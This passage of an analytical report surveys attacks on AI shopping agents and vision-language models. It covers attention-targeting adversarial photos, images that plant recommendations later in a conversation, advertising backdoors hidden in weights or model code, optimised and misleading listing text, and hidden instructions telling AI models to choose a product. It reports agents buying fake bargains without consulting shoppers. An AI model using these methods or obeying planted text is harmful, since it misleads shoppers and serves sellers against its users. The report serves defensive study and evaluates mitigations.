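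Better evidence comes from an attack that aims at attention directly. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, altered a product photo with a single goal: to increase its share of the attention that the model pays to the screenshot. In simplified form, they maximised the average of

$$\log \frac{A(\text{photo})}{A(\text{screenshot})}$$

where *A* is the attention that the model pays to that part of the image while it writes down its reasons for a choice. The formula contains no wanted click and no target picture. If attention were only a by-product of the choice, raising it shouldn't do much. In fact the agents chose the altered product in 83.7% of tests on average, compared with 20.7% for the unaltered photo. An attack that optimised the wanted answer directly, with the same budget, reached 61.1%.

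This doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because the altered pixels may also change how the model reads the photo in other ways. But attention and choice were linked even without an attack. Seip and Hein ranked the five products on each page by the attention they received, with 1 for the most. If attention had nothing to do with the choice, the chosen product's average rank would be 3. (The paper gives 2.5, which seems to be a mistake.) The averages for four models ranged from 1.43 to 2.19, so the agents tended to pick the product that received the most attention.

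### An attack that works in any position

Seip and Hein also drop the assumption that the attacker knows the full page layout. Their attacker knows that the shop shows five products in a grid, but not where the altered photo will appear or which rivals will surround it. The program therefore averages over all five positions and keeps swapping in different rivals while it adjusts the photo. In the test, the agent opens a browser, goes to a mock clothing shop and chooses from a grid of products that includes only rivals the program has never used. They tested 40 altered photos with a budget of 8/255, each in 25 different grids.

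| Model | Chose the product, unaltered photo | Chose the product, altered photo |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 20.2% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5% | 93.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.9% | 82.5% |
| EvoCUA | 21.6% | 75.4% |

These results are for the system prompt that the attacker used to compute the photos. With the study's four other system prompts, the attack usually worked about as well or somewhat worse.

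Seip and Hein left prices out of the shop so that every product would be an acceptable answer to the request. An agent that buys the altered T-shirt has therefore made no obvious mistake, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the attack would make an agent ignore a price limit. A second test, on a mock site for holiday lets, comes a little closer. It shows eight listings with prices, ratings and room types, and the photo takes up less of the screen. The attack raised the altered listing's average share from 11.2% to 50.5%, with results ranging from 25.5% on GLM-4.6V to 89.4% on Qwen3-VL. Extra information on the page seems to protect some agents a good deal and others hardly at all.

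The attack's main requirement is access to the model's weights. When companies build agents on open models, they often train them further, so an attacker may have the original model's weights but not the finished model's. Photos computed on Qwen3-VL worked almost as well on two models that other developers had derived from it. On a third, Cosmos-Reason2, the success rate fell to 57.8% or 35.0%, depending on the type of prompt. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken the attack, but it doesn't do so reliably.

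Larger models weren't reliably more resistant either. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the attack succeeded in 92.9% of tests on the model with 2 billion parameters, 97.5% with 4 billion, 93.3% with 8 billion and 71.5% with 32 billion.

Seip and Hein suggest that an agent is more vulnerable the more closely its ordinary choices follow its attention. Kimi-VL, which followed attention most closely, was the easiest to mislead, and EvoCUA, which followed it least, was the hardest. But of the two models in between, the one that followed attention more closely was harder to mislead, and four models are too few to establish a pattern.

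### Why a photo that misleads one model fails on another

Seip and Hein also tested the older CLIP attack by Wu and colleagues in the clothing shop. The attack failed, with agents choosing the altered product in 19.7% of cases, slightly less often than the unaltered one. Seip and Hein conclude that changes to CLIP embeddings don't carry over to these models.

That seems to conflict with the ETH watch tests, in which changes computed on CLIP encoders misled six commercial models. The attacks' targets and the way the photos were shown may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues moved one product's photo towards a picture of a more desirable product, and showed the models the photos directly. The attack in the clothing shop moved the photo towards a text about the attacker's goal, and the model saw it as a small part of a screenshot. The smaller size and vaguer target probably both weakened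 the attack. The clothing shop result is evidence against one way of using CLIP embeddings on a crowded page, but it doesn't show that attacks using them never transfer.

PriceBlind succeeded less often on other encoders. Its success rate fell least on EVA-CLIP, a close relative of CLIP, where it still succeeded in 52% of cases. Together with LLaVA's poor performance in the test shop, this suggests that an agent is most exposed when its encoder is public and widely used, because an attacker will probably have included it among the surrogates.

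Attacks that depend on a model's inner workings seem to transfer less well to other models. Seip and Hein used Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL together to compute altered photos, then tested them on two small closed models. The photos had almost no effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the altered product in 25.0% of tests, up from 21.0%, and GPT-5.4-nano in 17.9%, down from 20.9%. An attacker can't find out which parts of a closed model to target, and three open models evidently don't provide enough information to guess.

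### Agents from 2026

Open agents from 2026 are vulnerable when the attacker has their weights. One example is EvoCUA, in the table above, which dates from January 2026. Seip and Hein also attacked Qwen3.5-9B, which uses ordinary attention in only a quarter of its layers. They could target only those layers, but the agent still chose the altered product in about 67% of tests, compared with about 24% when the photo was unaltered.

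No published test seems to show an altered product photo leading one of the large closed agents of 2026 to complete a purchase. In the closest case, ChatGPT Atlas recommended the candy watch from a screenshot but bought nothing. No one seems to have repeated PriceBlind on current models either. Newer models may read prices more reliably than the GPT-4o of May 2024, which would make a price limit harder to break. But the caption tests showed that newer models aren't always harder to mislead about a picture.

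*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that agents reliably notice prices. The benchmark tests web agents in shops whose pages are designed to deceive the customer, for instance by adding items to the cart or changing the price on the way to the checkout. GPT-5.1 consistently failed to notice the changed price. With one of the benchmark's two prompts, Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed in 27% of the tasks with added items and in 90% of those with a changed price. These deceptions didn't use photos, and a seller on a marketplace can't normally alter the checkout. Even so, an agent that overlooks a price printed plainly on the page probably won't protect a customer from a photo that makes an expensive product look cheap.

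## Images that plant a recommendation for later in a conversation

The altered photos described so far each changed a model's judgment of the product they showed. An altered photo can also influence later advice about something it doesn't show. In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Schlarmann and Hein (2026) imagine an attacker who posts an attractive landmark photo online. A user downloads it, asks a chatbot where the place is, gets the right answer and moves on to other topics. Much later in the same conversation, the user asks which stock to buy, and the chatbot recommends GameStop.

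The attack works because an uploaded picture usually stays in the context, the material the model processes each time it writes an answer. The landmark photo is therefore still part of the input when the user asks about stocks, even if nobody has mentioned it for 25 questions.

### What the attacker optimises

The attacker wants the model to give a normal answer to an ordinary question and a planted answer to a question on the chosen topic. Schlarmann and Hein search for one picture that makes both likely:

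$$\max_{x}\; \log p(y_{\text{normal}} \mid q_{\text{normal}}, x) + \log p(y_{\text{planted}} \mid c_k, q_{\text{topic}}, x)$$

Here *x* is the altered picture, which must stay within 8/255 of the original. Each *q* is a question, each *y* is the attacker's desired answer, and *c*ₖ is the conversation before the question about the topic.

Schlarmann and Hein call the first term "benign anchoring". For the landmark photos, the normal question was "Where is this place?" and the target answer was the correct name and city. For photos of everyday scenes, the target answer was the caption the model gave the unaltered picture.

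An image gets a high sum of log probabilities only if it makes both answers fairly likely, as some invented numbers illustrate. An unaltered photo might give the normal answer a probability of 0.9 and the planted one 0.001, for a total of −7.0. A crude attack that makes the model recommend GameStop whatever the user asks might give them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, for a total of −4.6. An image that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 scores higher than either, at −1.4.

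The attacker doesn't know how long the user will chat before raising the topic. The program therefore starts with a short conversation, adds another question and answer every five steps until it reaches eight turns, and then starts over. Schlarmann and Hein call this "context-cycling".

### Up to 27 turns

The researchers attacked three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, with full access to the weights. The planted answers recommended the Motorola Moto G56 phone, an "Apple iCar" that doesn't exist, GameStop shares and a vote for the "National Freedom Party". The longest test conversations had 27 turns, with 25 unrelated questions between the opening question about the picture and the final question about the topic. The text between the picture and the final question could exceed 10,000 tokens.

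An attempt counted as a success only if the model gave the planted recommendation and had not mentioned the product in any earlier answer. An attempt also failed if the answer named certain competitors, for example by recommending the Motorola but adding that an iPhone was a good alternative. The measure therefore probably understates how often a user would see the planted recommendation.

Schlarmann and Hein plot the success rate against the number of turns. In their discussion, they call the rates "substantial" without putting a number on them, and report that the attack worked on at least some pictures for every model and every topic. A comparison of four versions on Qwen3-VL shows more clearly what happens as a conversation gets longer:

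| Version of the attack | Result as the conversation gets longer |
|---|---|
| Planted answer only | Fails almost completely after the first turn |
| With benign anchoring | Works better, but only in very short conversations |
| With anchoring and a fixed eight-turn conversation | Works considerably better at all lengths |
| With anchoring and context-cycling | Works best, especially after several turns |

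The first version also mentioned GameStop in answers to unrelated questions, which would have made the user suspicious. These mentions usually came early in the conversation.

Each test set contained only 20 pictures, so small differences between models or conversation lengths could be due to chance. At a 50% success rate, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way. An attacker can still prepare many pictures and post only those that work, as with the watch photos.

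### Questions the attacker did not foresee

The attacker's program used six of the unrelated questions during optimisation. Schlarmann and Hein also tested two sets of 25 questions it had not used, one on mixed subjects and one about planning a holiday. The model wrote new answers each time, so the conversation differed from the one the attacker had prepared for. The attack still worked, and rewording both the opening question and the question about the topic reduced its success only slightly.

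This is a better result than earlier attacks would suggest. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, altered pictures to make a model give a fixed answer, such as a refusal to help, and then asked other questions about the same pictures. The table compares ordinary projected gradient descent with their own method, which also increases the attention that the model pays to the picture at the expense of the question:

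| Model and attack | Same question | Similar question | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, ordinary | 69.2% | 52.0% | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5, new method | 98.0% | 86.0% | 67.4% |
| InternVL-2.5, ordinary | 92.8% | 34.1% | 3.5% |
| InternVL-2.5, new method | 97.8% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, ordinary | 26.8% | 12.2% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, new method | 88.0% | 79.0% | 66.2% |

The ordinary attack on InternVL-2.5 almost stops working when the question changes, so an image prepared for one question may have no effect on the next. The new method overcomes this by making the model largely ignore the question. A planted recommendation needs a more selective attack, because the model must still use the question to distinguish a query about holidays from one about phones. The two studies used different models and measures of success, so their success rates aren't comparable.

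### Closed models

Schlarmann and Hein did not make the attack work on a closed model, one available only through a company's interface, and they call such attacks an open challenge. But they tested two models that other developers had built from Qwen3-VL, one for Southeast Asian languages and one for medicine. Pictures computed on Qwen3-VL misled both models about as often as they misled Qwen3-VL itself. A company that builds its assistant on a public model may therefore be exposed even if it keeps its own version secret.

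The attack may not work on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in its present form. The altered watch photo worked on other models because it changed what the picture resembled, and many encoders measure resemblance in similar ways. But changing which landmark a photo resembles would not make a model recommend GameStop shares. The attacker has to make a specific model write a particular sentence, and the similar attacks described earlier lost most of their effect on models they weren't designed for. The newer Qwen3-VL also generally resisted the attack better than Qwen2.5-VL, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

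### Compared with an altered product photo

A seller's altered photo reaches every shopper whose assistant looks at that listing, and those shoppers are already choosing a product. A planted recommendation reaches a user only if they share the image with a chatbot and later ask for relevant buying advice in the same conversation, which is much rarer. Suppose 100,000 people see the landmark photo, 1% of them share it with a chatbot that runs on the attacked model, and 1% of those later ask in the same conversation which phone to buy. The recommendation could then reach only ten people. I made up these percentages, but Schlarmann and Hein didn't measure the real ones, and their conclusion that large-scale manipulation is feasible depends on them. The attack also fails if the user starts a new conversation before asking, and presumably if the chatbot drops old pictures to save space.

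The attacker doesn't need a product listing or access to a marketplace. The picture can show anything, so the attacker can choose one that people want to ask about.

The effect is also harder to trace. When an assistant praises a cheap watch too highly, it's natural to check the watch's photo and suspect its seller. A user who gets bad advice about phones has no reason to think of a landmark photo from 25 questions earlier. Someone who did suspect the photo could ask the same question again without it, which might reveal the cause but wouldn't identify the attacker. Anyone who holds GameStop shares gains if others buy them, and the person who posted the photo may be anonymous.

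A seller could in principle combine the two methods in a product photo that the model describes accurately until the shopper asks which product to buy. Nobody seems to have tested this on a shopping page. If it worked, a marketplace that checked photos by asking a model to describe them would find nothing wrong.

### A model trained to advertise

All these attacks alter the picture and leave the model untouched. An attacker can instead alter the model by building in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger.

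Many backdoors activate only when the model receives a special picture. The one in *FreqDoor* (2026), for instance, stays dormant until a predefined visual pattern appears, so the attacker has to get that pattern into a picture the model receives. *Hidden Ads* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its backdoor activates during ordinary use, when the user asks for a recommendation and their picture or question concerns a chosen subject, such as food. The model then answers the question correctly and adds a slogan, such as "Visit Food.com for the best healthy food deals and selection."

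Yao and colleagues used four kinds of training example to teach a model this rule. Some contained both the subject and a request for a recommendation, some only the subject, some only the request, and some neither. The slogan followed the answer only in the first kind. Without the second and third kinds, the model might have learned to add the slogan when only one of the two was present, such as when a user uploaded a picture of food without asking for a recommendation.

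They tested three levels of access. At the lowest, the attacker writes the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives the model. At the next, the attacker adds 32 learned vectors to the input but leaves the model alone. At the highest, the attacker retrains the model's weights and distributes the result for others to download. The table gives the share of food-related requests for recommendations that produced the slogan:

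| Model | System prompt | Learned vectors | Retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 16% | 94% | 97% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 7% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90% | 92% | 97% |

The system prompt worked well only on Qwen3-VL, the largest of the three models, probably because that model follows complicated instructions better. But nearly a third of its slogans appeared where they shouldn't have, and its accuracy on food questions fell from 64% to 50%. Retraining avoided both problems. The retrained models' accuracy was within three points of models retrained on clean data, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't expose the attack.

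The results for cars were weaker. On the retrained Qwen3-VL, 73% of the relevant requests produced the slogan, and 22% of the slogans appeared in answers to other questions. This can be reconciled with the "near-zero false positives" in the abstract if the test set had the same mix as the training set, where only about one example in eight was supposed to end with the car slogan. The model would then have advertised in response to about 3% of the other questions. Yao and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the small number of examples with the car slogan. This can't be the whole explanation, because cars also had the worst results with Qwen3-VL's system prompt, which involved no training.

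Checking the user's pictures for tampering can't stop this attack, because an unaltered photo of a sandwich triggers it. The effect on the shopper may be modest, though, since the slogan comes after a correct answer and reads like an advertisement. The experiments don't measure whether anyone would follow it. A recommendation for one brand hidden inside the answer would be more valuable to a seller and harder to recognise.

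### Advertising in the model's code

A supplier can also leave the training and the weights alone and alter the code that runs the model. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, added a few lines that look for a trigger word. If the word appears in the user's question, the code changes the numbers that the model passes from one layer to the next:

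$$\tilde{h} = h + T \cdot \lambda\,(\mu_{\text{BMW}} - \mu_{\text{other}})$$

*h* is the original numbers at the chosen layer. *T* is 1 if the trigger word is present and almost 0 otherwise. The two μ terms are averages from running the model on 50 photos of BMWs and 50 of other cars, so their difference points from "another make" towards "BMW". λ sets the strength of the push.

Briglia and colleagues tested the altered models on 7,517 photos of cars that were not BMWs, using "car" as the trigger word. LLaVA-1.5 misidentified the car as a BMW in 99.8% of cases and Qwen3-VL in 99.1%. These rates depend on λ, the strength of the push. On LLaVA-1.5, the success rate was 59.9% at λ = 1 and 99.8% at λ = 2, but it fell to zero at λ = 4, where the push disrupted the model's ability to generate answers.

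In the answers that Briglia and colleagues call "advertising responses", the models misidentify a car's make, and nobody asked them what to buy. If an assistant mistakes the Toyota in a shopper's photo for a BMW, that gives the shopper no reason to choose a BMW. In a comparison of two cars, the same push would presumably make both look like BMWs, so it wouldn't favour the real BMW. An attacker might be able to compute a different push that changes the recommendation itself, but the 99.8% figure doesn't measure how well that would work.

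The attack would mainly harm businesses that build assistants from downloaded models. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lets suppliers distribute their own code with the weights, and many legitimate models require such code. Training a downloaded model further doesn't remove the trigger detector, because the detector has no adjustable weights.

Reading the code may not reveal the backdoor either. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine-learning practitioners clean and altered versions of the files for two models and asked which they preferred. Eight preferred the altered version of Qwen3-VL, and ten preferred the altered version of BLIP, an older model. Nobody raised a security concern. They were then told that a backdoor might be present and given five more minutes to look. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP. The sample was small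 and the time was short, but the practitioners already had the right files, which a real auditor would first have to find.

An altered picture may also be able to set off a backdoor of this kind. A language model receives pictures in the same format as words, so an attacker could look for a picture whose numbers match those of a secret trigger word, as *Under the Skin* (2026) describes. The picture could then activate a text backdoor without anyone typing the word. This would not work against a code-based detector like the one for "car", which checks the typed words themselves.

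## Manipulation through listing text, ratings and reviews

A seller can try to win an assistant's recommendation without altering the photo, because most assistants also read the description, price, star rating and reviews, all of which the seller writes or can influence. If a few false sentences work as well as thousands of computed pixel changes, few sellers will bother to alter photos.

### An optimised string on a product page

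Research on optimised listing text goes back to Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*. They gave Llama-2, an open language model from Meta, a list of ten invented coffee machines with prices, ratings and short descriptions, and asked it for affordable ones. It almost never recommended the ColdBrew Master, which cost $199. They then added a string of text to that machine's entry and searched for the string with the lowest loss:

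$$L(s) = -\log p(\text{“1. ColdBrew Master”} \mid \text{prompt containing } s)$$

Here *s* is the string, and *p* is the probability that the model opens its list with the ColdBrew Master. The loss falls from 4.6 when *p* is 1% to 0.1 when *p* is 90%.

The search resembles the one for pixels, except that a word can't be changed by a small amount, the way a colour value can go from 120 to 121. The program therefore uses the gradient only to suggest replacements. It starts from a row of dummy symbols, picks one position at a time, and swaps the token there for one that should lower the loss. After 100 rounds, the ColdBrew Master had gone from being absent from the answer to being listed first. The finished string is mostly a meaningless mix of word fragments and punctuation.

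The string's effect depended on the order of the products. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the list, the string raised the ColdBrew Master's rank in only about 40% of 200 runs and made no difference in most of the others. For a cheaper machine that usually came second, a string prepared for one fixed order lowered its rank about as often as it raised it. Both strings became more reliable when the list was shuffled during the search for them. Seip and Hein later did something similar when they prepared their photos to work in any position in a grid.

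In the one full answer that the paper prints, Llama-2 calls the $199 machine "relatively inexpensive", recommends a $349 machine in third place, and leaves out a $29 French press. Either the model was already bad at judging affordability, or the string disrupted more of the answer than its first line. Kumar and Lakkaraju didn't test closed models, but they cite earlier work in which similar strings transferred to GPT-4. Anyone who opened the product page would notice the gibberish, so later attacks, including the text part of Du and colleagues' ranking attack, try to keep the wording fluent.

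### Misleading text that reads normally

A seller may not need optimisation. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested text that any copywriter could produce. The researchers wrote 600 shopping requests, 100 each for AI meeting transcription tools, baby monitors, carry-on backpacks, air purifiers, noise-cancelling headphones and office chairs. ChatGPT's shopping research feature supplied about 20 candidate products per request, along with web pages about them. For each request, the researchers chose three products that were not the right answer and promoted them one at a time by having GPT-5.5 write a misleading ten-line text about the product, as if from its seller. They left all the other sources truthful.

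The misleading texts combine seven techniques. A seller can:

- claim a feature that the product lacks
- leave out a limitation that matters to the buyer
- bury the shopper's actual needs under irrelevant praise
- present sales copy as an independent guide
- add vague references to experts or benchmarks
- repeat the words of likely questions in headings and FAQs
- address instructions to the AI model

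Wen and colleagues built 22 versions from these. Eight of them imitate content a real seller might publish, such as a buyer's guide or a one-sided comparison.

One measure of harm is how often the promoted product appears among the model's top three recommendations. The other is how often the first recommendation, whichever product it is, breaks at least one of the shopper's firm requirements, such as a size limit for a backpack. For comparison, GPT-5.5 also wrote a truthful text in the same ten-line format that kept the product's relevant limitation.

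Compared with that truthful text, misleading text raised the first measure by up to 83.2 percentage points and the second by up to 63.8. The 83.2-point rise was for Devstral Small 2, an open model from Mistral, which put the promoted product in its top three in 12.7% of cases with the truthful text and 95.9% with the most effective misleading text. A relative rise of 83% would have taken that share only to about 23%. In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, Wen and colleagues wrote the rises with a percent sign, and one passage gave them as 82.8% and 59.3%, but these were also changes in percentage points.

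The table gives averages over the eight realistic texts. The last column adds the most effective of the five mitigations that the researchers tried, which is described below:

| Model and measure | Truthful text | Misleading text | Misleading text with evidence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, product in top three | 3.4% | 79.6% | 49.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, first choice breaks a requirement | 16.9% | 75.6% | 46.6% |
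| Qwen3.6-27B, product in top three | 8.1% | 78.3% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, first choice breaks a requirement | 24.2% | 83.7% | 42.1% |
| Devstral Small 2, product in top three | 12.7% | 90.9% | 73.2% |
| Devstral Small 2, first choice breaks a requirement | 41.1% | 90.7% | 78.9% |

Random selection from 20 products would put a given one in the top three 15% of the time, so the models handled the truthful texts sensibly. They were less reliable at meeting requirements. Even without an attack, Devstral's first choice failed to meet a requirement in about two out of five cases.

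The attack rarely pushed suitable products out of Gemma's top three, which still included at least one in 67.9% of cases, down from 71.2%. Gemma seems to have ranked the promoted product above them, usually first. A shopper who compares all three recommendations can therefore still find a suitable product, but a purchasing agent that buys the first one will usually buy an unsuitable one.

When the misleading text changed the evidence that Gemma cited, its answer overlooked the product's flaw in 54.1% of cases, compared with 6.7% when the cited evidence stayed the same. Recognising the flaw often did not keep the product out of the top three. The product ranked there in 58.6% of answers that recognised the flaw, compared with 92.8% of those that overlooked it.

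All three models in the table are open and fairly small. The researchers also tried a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and its top-three rate rose from 4.6% to 72.6%. They did not test the leading closed models. GPT-5.5 decided which requirements each product met, and humans checked only 60 cases. The product was also on the shortlist from the start in every test, whereas a real seller must first get the assistant to find the page.

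### What simple instructions recovered

The five mitigations are instructions that a developer can add without retraining the model. The evidence check tells the model to review the candidates before ranking them and note which claims the sources support or contradict. Based on the table's figures, it reversed 56% of the rise in top-three placements on Qwen, 39% on Gemma and 23% on Devstral. The promoted product still appeared several times as often as with truthful text.

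A general warning to treat unsupported claims with caution lowered the top-three rate by 15.1 points on Gemma, 11.0 on Qwen and 2.8 on Devstral. Asking the model to weigh all sources evenly lowered it somewhat less on Gemma and Qwen. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the sources made almost no difference on Gemma and Devstral and slightly raised the rate on Qwen. This was unlikely to help, because most of the misleading texts contain no instructions.

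Asking the model to justify its recommendations with citations raised the promoted product's top-three rate on Qwen from 78.3% to 85.8%. On Gemma, the rate fell by 15.0 points, but the overall quality of the ranking fell even more. A model asked only for reasons can quote the seller's text. The evidence check probably works better because it makes the model look for contradictions before it settles on a ranking.

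### The fake bargain

Ratings and prices are in principle simpler to manipulate than descriptions because they are single numbers. Slobodan Manić of the publication No Hacks tested whether shopping models accept numbers that look too good to be true. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for online marketers, republished his results in November 2026. The test is one author's work and has not been peer reviewed, but he posted every request and answer online.

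Manić sent nine models shopping 6,156 times for six kinds of Christmas present, from slippers to an air fryer. Each model could search ten invented listings, ask the shopper a question, and buy. On 3,240 of the trips, one listing was a fake bargain with a perfect 5.0 rating from tens of thousands of reviews, at a fifth to a quarter of the usual price. The fake scented candle cost $6 and had 39,000 reviews, while the other candles cost $24 to $40. The models bought the fake on 37% of these trips:

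| Model | Bought the fake bargain |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 42% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% |
| Claude Haiku | 60% |

A Russian news report on the test, *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026), identifies the best and worst models as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Both come from Anthropic, so a shopper can't judge the risk by the company. Each company's most expensive model was its best performer, but Manić can only guess that Opus's perfect record has to do with its training.

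The models bought the fake on 65% of trips when it came first in the list and on 34% when it came anywhere else. The wording of the request mattered even more. They bought it 19% of the time when Manić stated no preference, 40% when he asked for the very best, and 53% when he asked for the best value. Qian and Kang's altered photos also worked best on agents that were told to find a good deal.

The models expressed suspicion 315 times and bought the fake in 137 of those cases, or 43%. That is slightly above the average for all trips, so models that expressed doubt were no less likely to buy the fake. The comparison is rough because some models don't show their reasoning. Claude Sonnet wrote of one air fryer, "The price is so far below the rest that it could be a trap", and then bought it because nothing else in the data confirmed the suspicion. Across all 315 cases, the models asked the shopper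 only ten questions, all about slipper sizes.

Sonnet had a point about the data, because nothing in the listings showed that the reviews were false or that the shop would not deliver. If the reviews were real and the candle arrived, a $6 candle that 39,000 people loved would be an excellent purchase, though a sensible human assistant would still have asked before buying. Because the listings contained no real evidence of fraud, the test measures how readily models accept implausible numbers and can't show how often they would overlook such evidence.

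The fake combined a perfect rating, a huge number of reviews and a very low price. Manić didn't vary them separately, but the rating may have mattered most. In the trips without a fake, each listing had at most one advantage, and the one with a 4.9-star rating won 78% of the time, compared with 16% for the one with a lower price and 4% for the one with a full refund. Which number is most effective to fake may also depend on the model. In Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog*, two Claude models favoured the coffee with the most reviews among 20 actual products, while Claude Opus 5 chose a medium roast in 48 of 50 attempts because it seemed the safest choice.

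Each set of listings also included one with a note, invisible to people, telling AI models to choose it. The models chose it in 14 of 6,156 trips, and the model was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each time. In 2024, Nestaas and colleagues got Bing to favour one camera with a hidden instruction. Newer models are probably better at ignoring such notes, but this test also made it hard for the note to work, because the listing had no other advantage and most of its rivals had one, such as a higher rating. The note might have worked more often on a product that was already as good as the best alternative.

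Manić ran the models directly, without the checks that the ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude apps may add. The experiment used only six products, so the exact percentages would probably change with another catalogue. But the differences between models, positions and requests are too large to be chance, and they come from current commercial models, which most of the photo experiments did not test.

### Fake reviews in AI summaries

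Many assistants summarise reviews instead of showing them to the shopper. When Amazon added AI summaries to its product pages in August 2023, Brett Hollenbeck, a marketing professor at UCLA, predicted that sellers would immediately try to manipulate them (Marketplace, *Can AI product review summaries help us make better purchase decisions*, 2023). Zhai and Ching later looked for the effect in Amazon data in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (2026).

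By their account, Amazon generates its summary in three steps. A program first extracts the keywords that reviews mention most often, such as "battery life". Another program classifies the reviews that mention each keyword as positive or negative about it. A small language model then turns the results into a paragraph. Unlike an average star rating, which counts every review equally, this process leaves out reviews that mention none of the common keywords.

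This rule favors fake reviews because they resemble each other. Someone paid to praise a product tends to list its general merits, while a real customer may write about a hinge that broke. In an archive of Amazon reviews, Zhai and Ching found that probable fakes averaged 61 words, compared with 45 for the others. About 50% of the probable fakes mentioned common themes, compared with 42% of the others. If a fifth of a product's reviews were fake, these rates alone would distort the summary only slightly, raising the fakes' share of its material from 20% to about 23%.

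The gap looks larger on Amazon itself. Zhai and Ching took 16,921 products from popular searches and picked out suspicious ones using RateBud, a website that grades the credibility of Amazon reviews. They added up the reviews behind each keyword and divided by the total number of reviews. The result was 74% for suspicious products and 40% for the rest, although a review that mentions two keywords may count twice. After adjusting for ratings and comparing products on the same page of search results, they found that the summaries of suspicious products sounded about a tenth of a star more positive.

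Nobody outside Amazon knows for certain which reviews are fake, so the study relies on such proxies. Sellers who buy reviews usually refund the reviewer's purchase, so fake reviews cost more for expensive products. The study's other comparison, between products sold by Amazon itself and those sold by others, showed no difference in tone above about $100, which supports the study's explanation.

The evidence on sales is weaker. After Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales ranks of suspicious products improved by around 20% relative to other products, and the two groups had shown no clear difference in trend before then. But the researchers selected the products in September 2025, after the sales period they studied, and RateBud's grade depends partly on how fast reviews arrive. A product that became popular for ordinary reasons might therefore look suspicious later.

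Summaries can also exaggerate criticism, which a seller might exploit to sabotage a competitor. A Bloomberg investigation, published in The Star as *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023), found that the summary for a set of mason jars mentioned rusting lids, although only 16 customers had complained about rust and the jars had more than 3,000 ratings. The summary for a backpack left out its poor-quality straps, which more than 900 customers had criticised. If 16 complaints can be enough to affect a summary, a competitor would need few fake ones. However, Zhai and Ching note that negative fake reviews of competitors are rare on Amazon, because buying reviews is expensive and there are many competitors to attack. The Bloomberg examples also date from the summary feature's first months.

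The process that Zhai and Ching describe uses only text, so customers' photos don't affect it. A shopping assistant that reads whole pages as screenshots could see those photos, and an altered review photo might then influence its summary of customers' opinions. No published study seems to have measured this.

### Text, ratings and pixels compared

The figures in the last column below come from different models, products and definitions of success, so they indicate only roughly how strong each method is.

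| Method | Skill needed | What a shopper can see | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string | Programming and a public model's weights | Gibberish in the description | A machine that Llama-2 did not list rose to first place |
| Misleading description | Ordinary writing, or a chatbot | Normal text that may be false or incomplete | Top-three placements rose from 3–13% to 78–91% on three open models |
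| Hidden note to the AI | Very little | Nothing on the visible page | Chosen on 14 of 6,156 trips |
| Perfect rating and tiny price | Little, but many fake reviews | An offer that looks too good to be true | Bought on 37% of trips, from 0% to 60% by model |
| Fake reviews in a summary | Little | Reviews that look genuine | Summaries about 0.1 stars more positive |
| Altered photo | Programming and public image encoders | Apparently the same photo | All six models changed their advice on one pair of watches |

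The last row refers to Zhang and colleagues' test with the cheap watch and the G-Shock, in which the models received no page text.

Du and colleagues come closest to directly comparing photos and text. In their ranking test, the altered photo usually helped more than the added text. But the text had to fit the existing description and avoid giveaway words, whereas the sellers imagined by Wen and colleagues could claim features that their products lacked. A seller willing to lie can probably do much better with text than Du and colleagues did.

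A misleading description takes the least preparation of any method with a large measured effect. The seller doesn't have to choose a target picture, guess which image encoder the assistant uses or test several versions of a photo. The description also works on assistants that don't process photos. A fake rating is harder to arrange because the seller needs thousands of accounts or paid reviewers to produce the reviews.

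Another advantage of fake reviews over altered pixels is that they also persuade people who don't use an assistant. The British consumer organisation Which? gave 9,988 people a choice of five products, one of which it advises against buying, and fake reviews led them to choose poor products instead of better ones. In research described by UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, people repeatedly trusted products with bought reviews and suspected honest ones. Language models now write such reviews cheaply, and *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor machines can tell them from real ones.

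False text leaves more evidence than an altered photo, however. A parent whose baby monitor lacks a promised feature can point to the sentence that promised it, and an assistant can compare that sentence with the manufacturer's specifications. An altered photo makes no written claim and looks like the watch the buyer receives. Altering photos is therefore most useful to a seller who doesn't want to put a lie in writing, or whose customers upload pictures to an assistant without the rest of the listing.

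## What a seller stands to gain and what it costs

Misleading text takes less preparation than an altered photo, but either is profitable only if enough shoppers ask an assistant what to buy and follow its advice.

### How much buying passes through assistants

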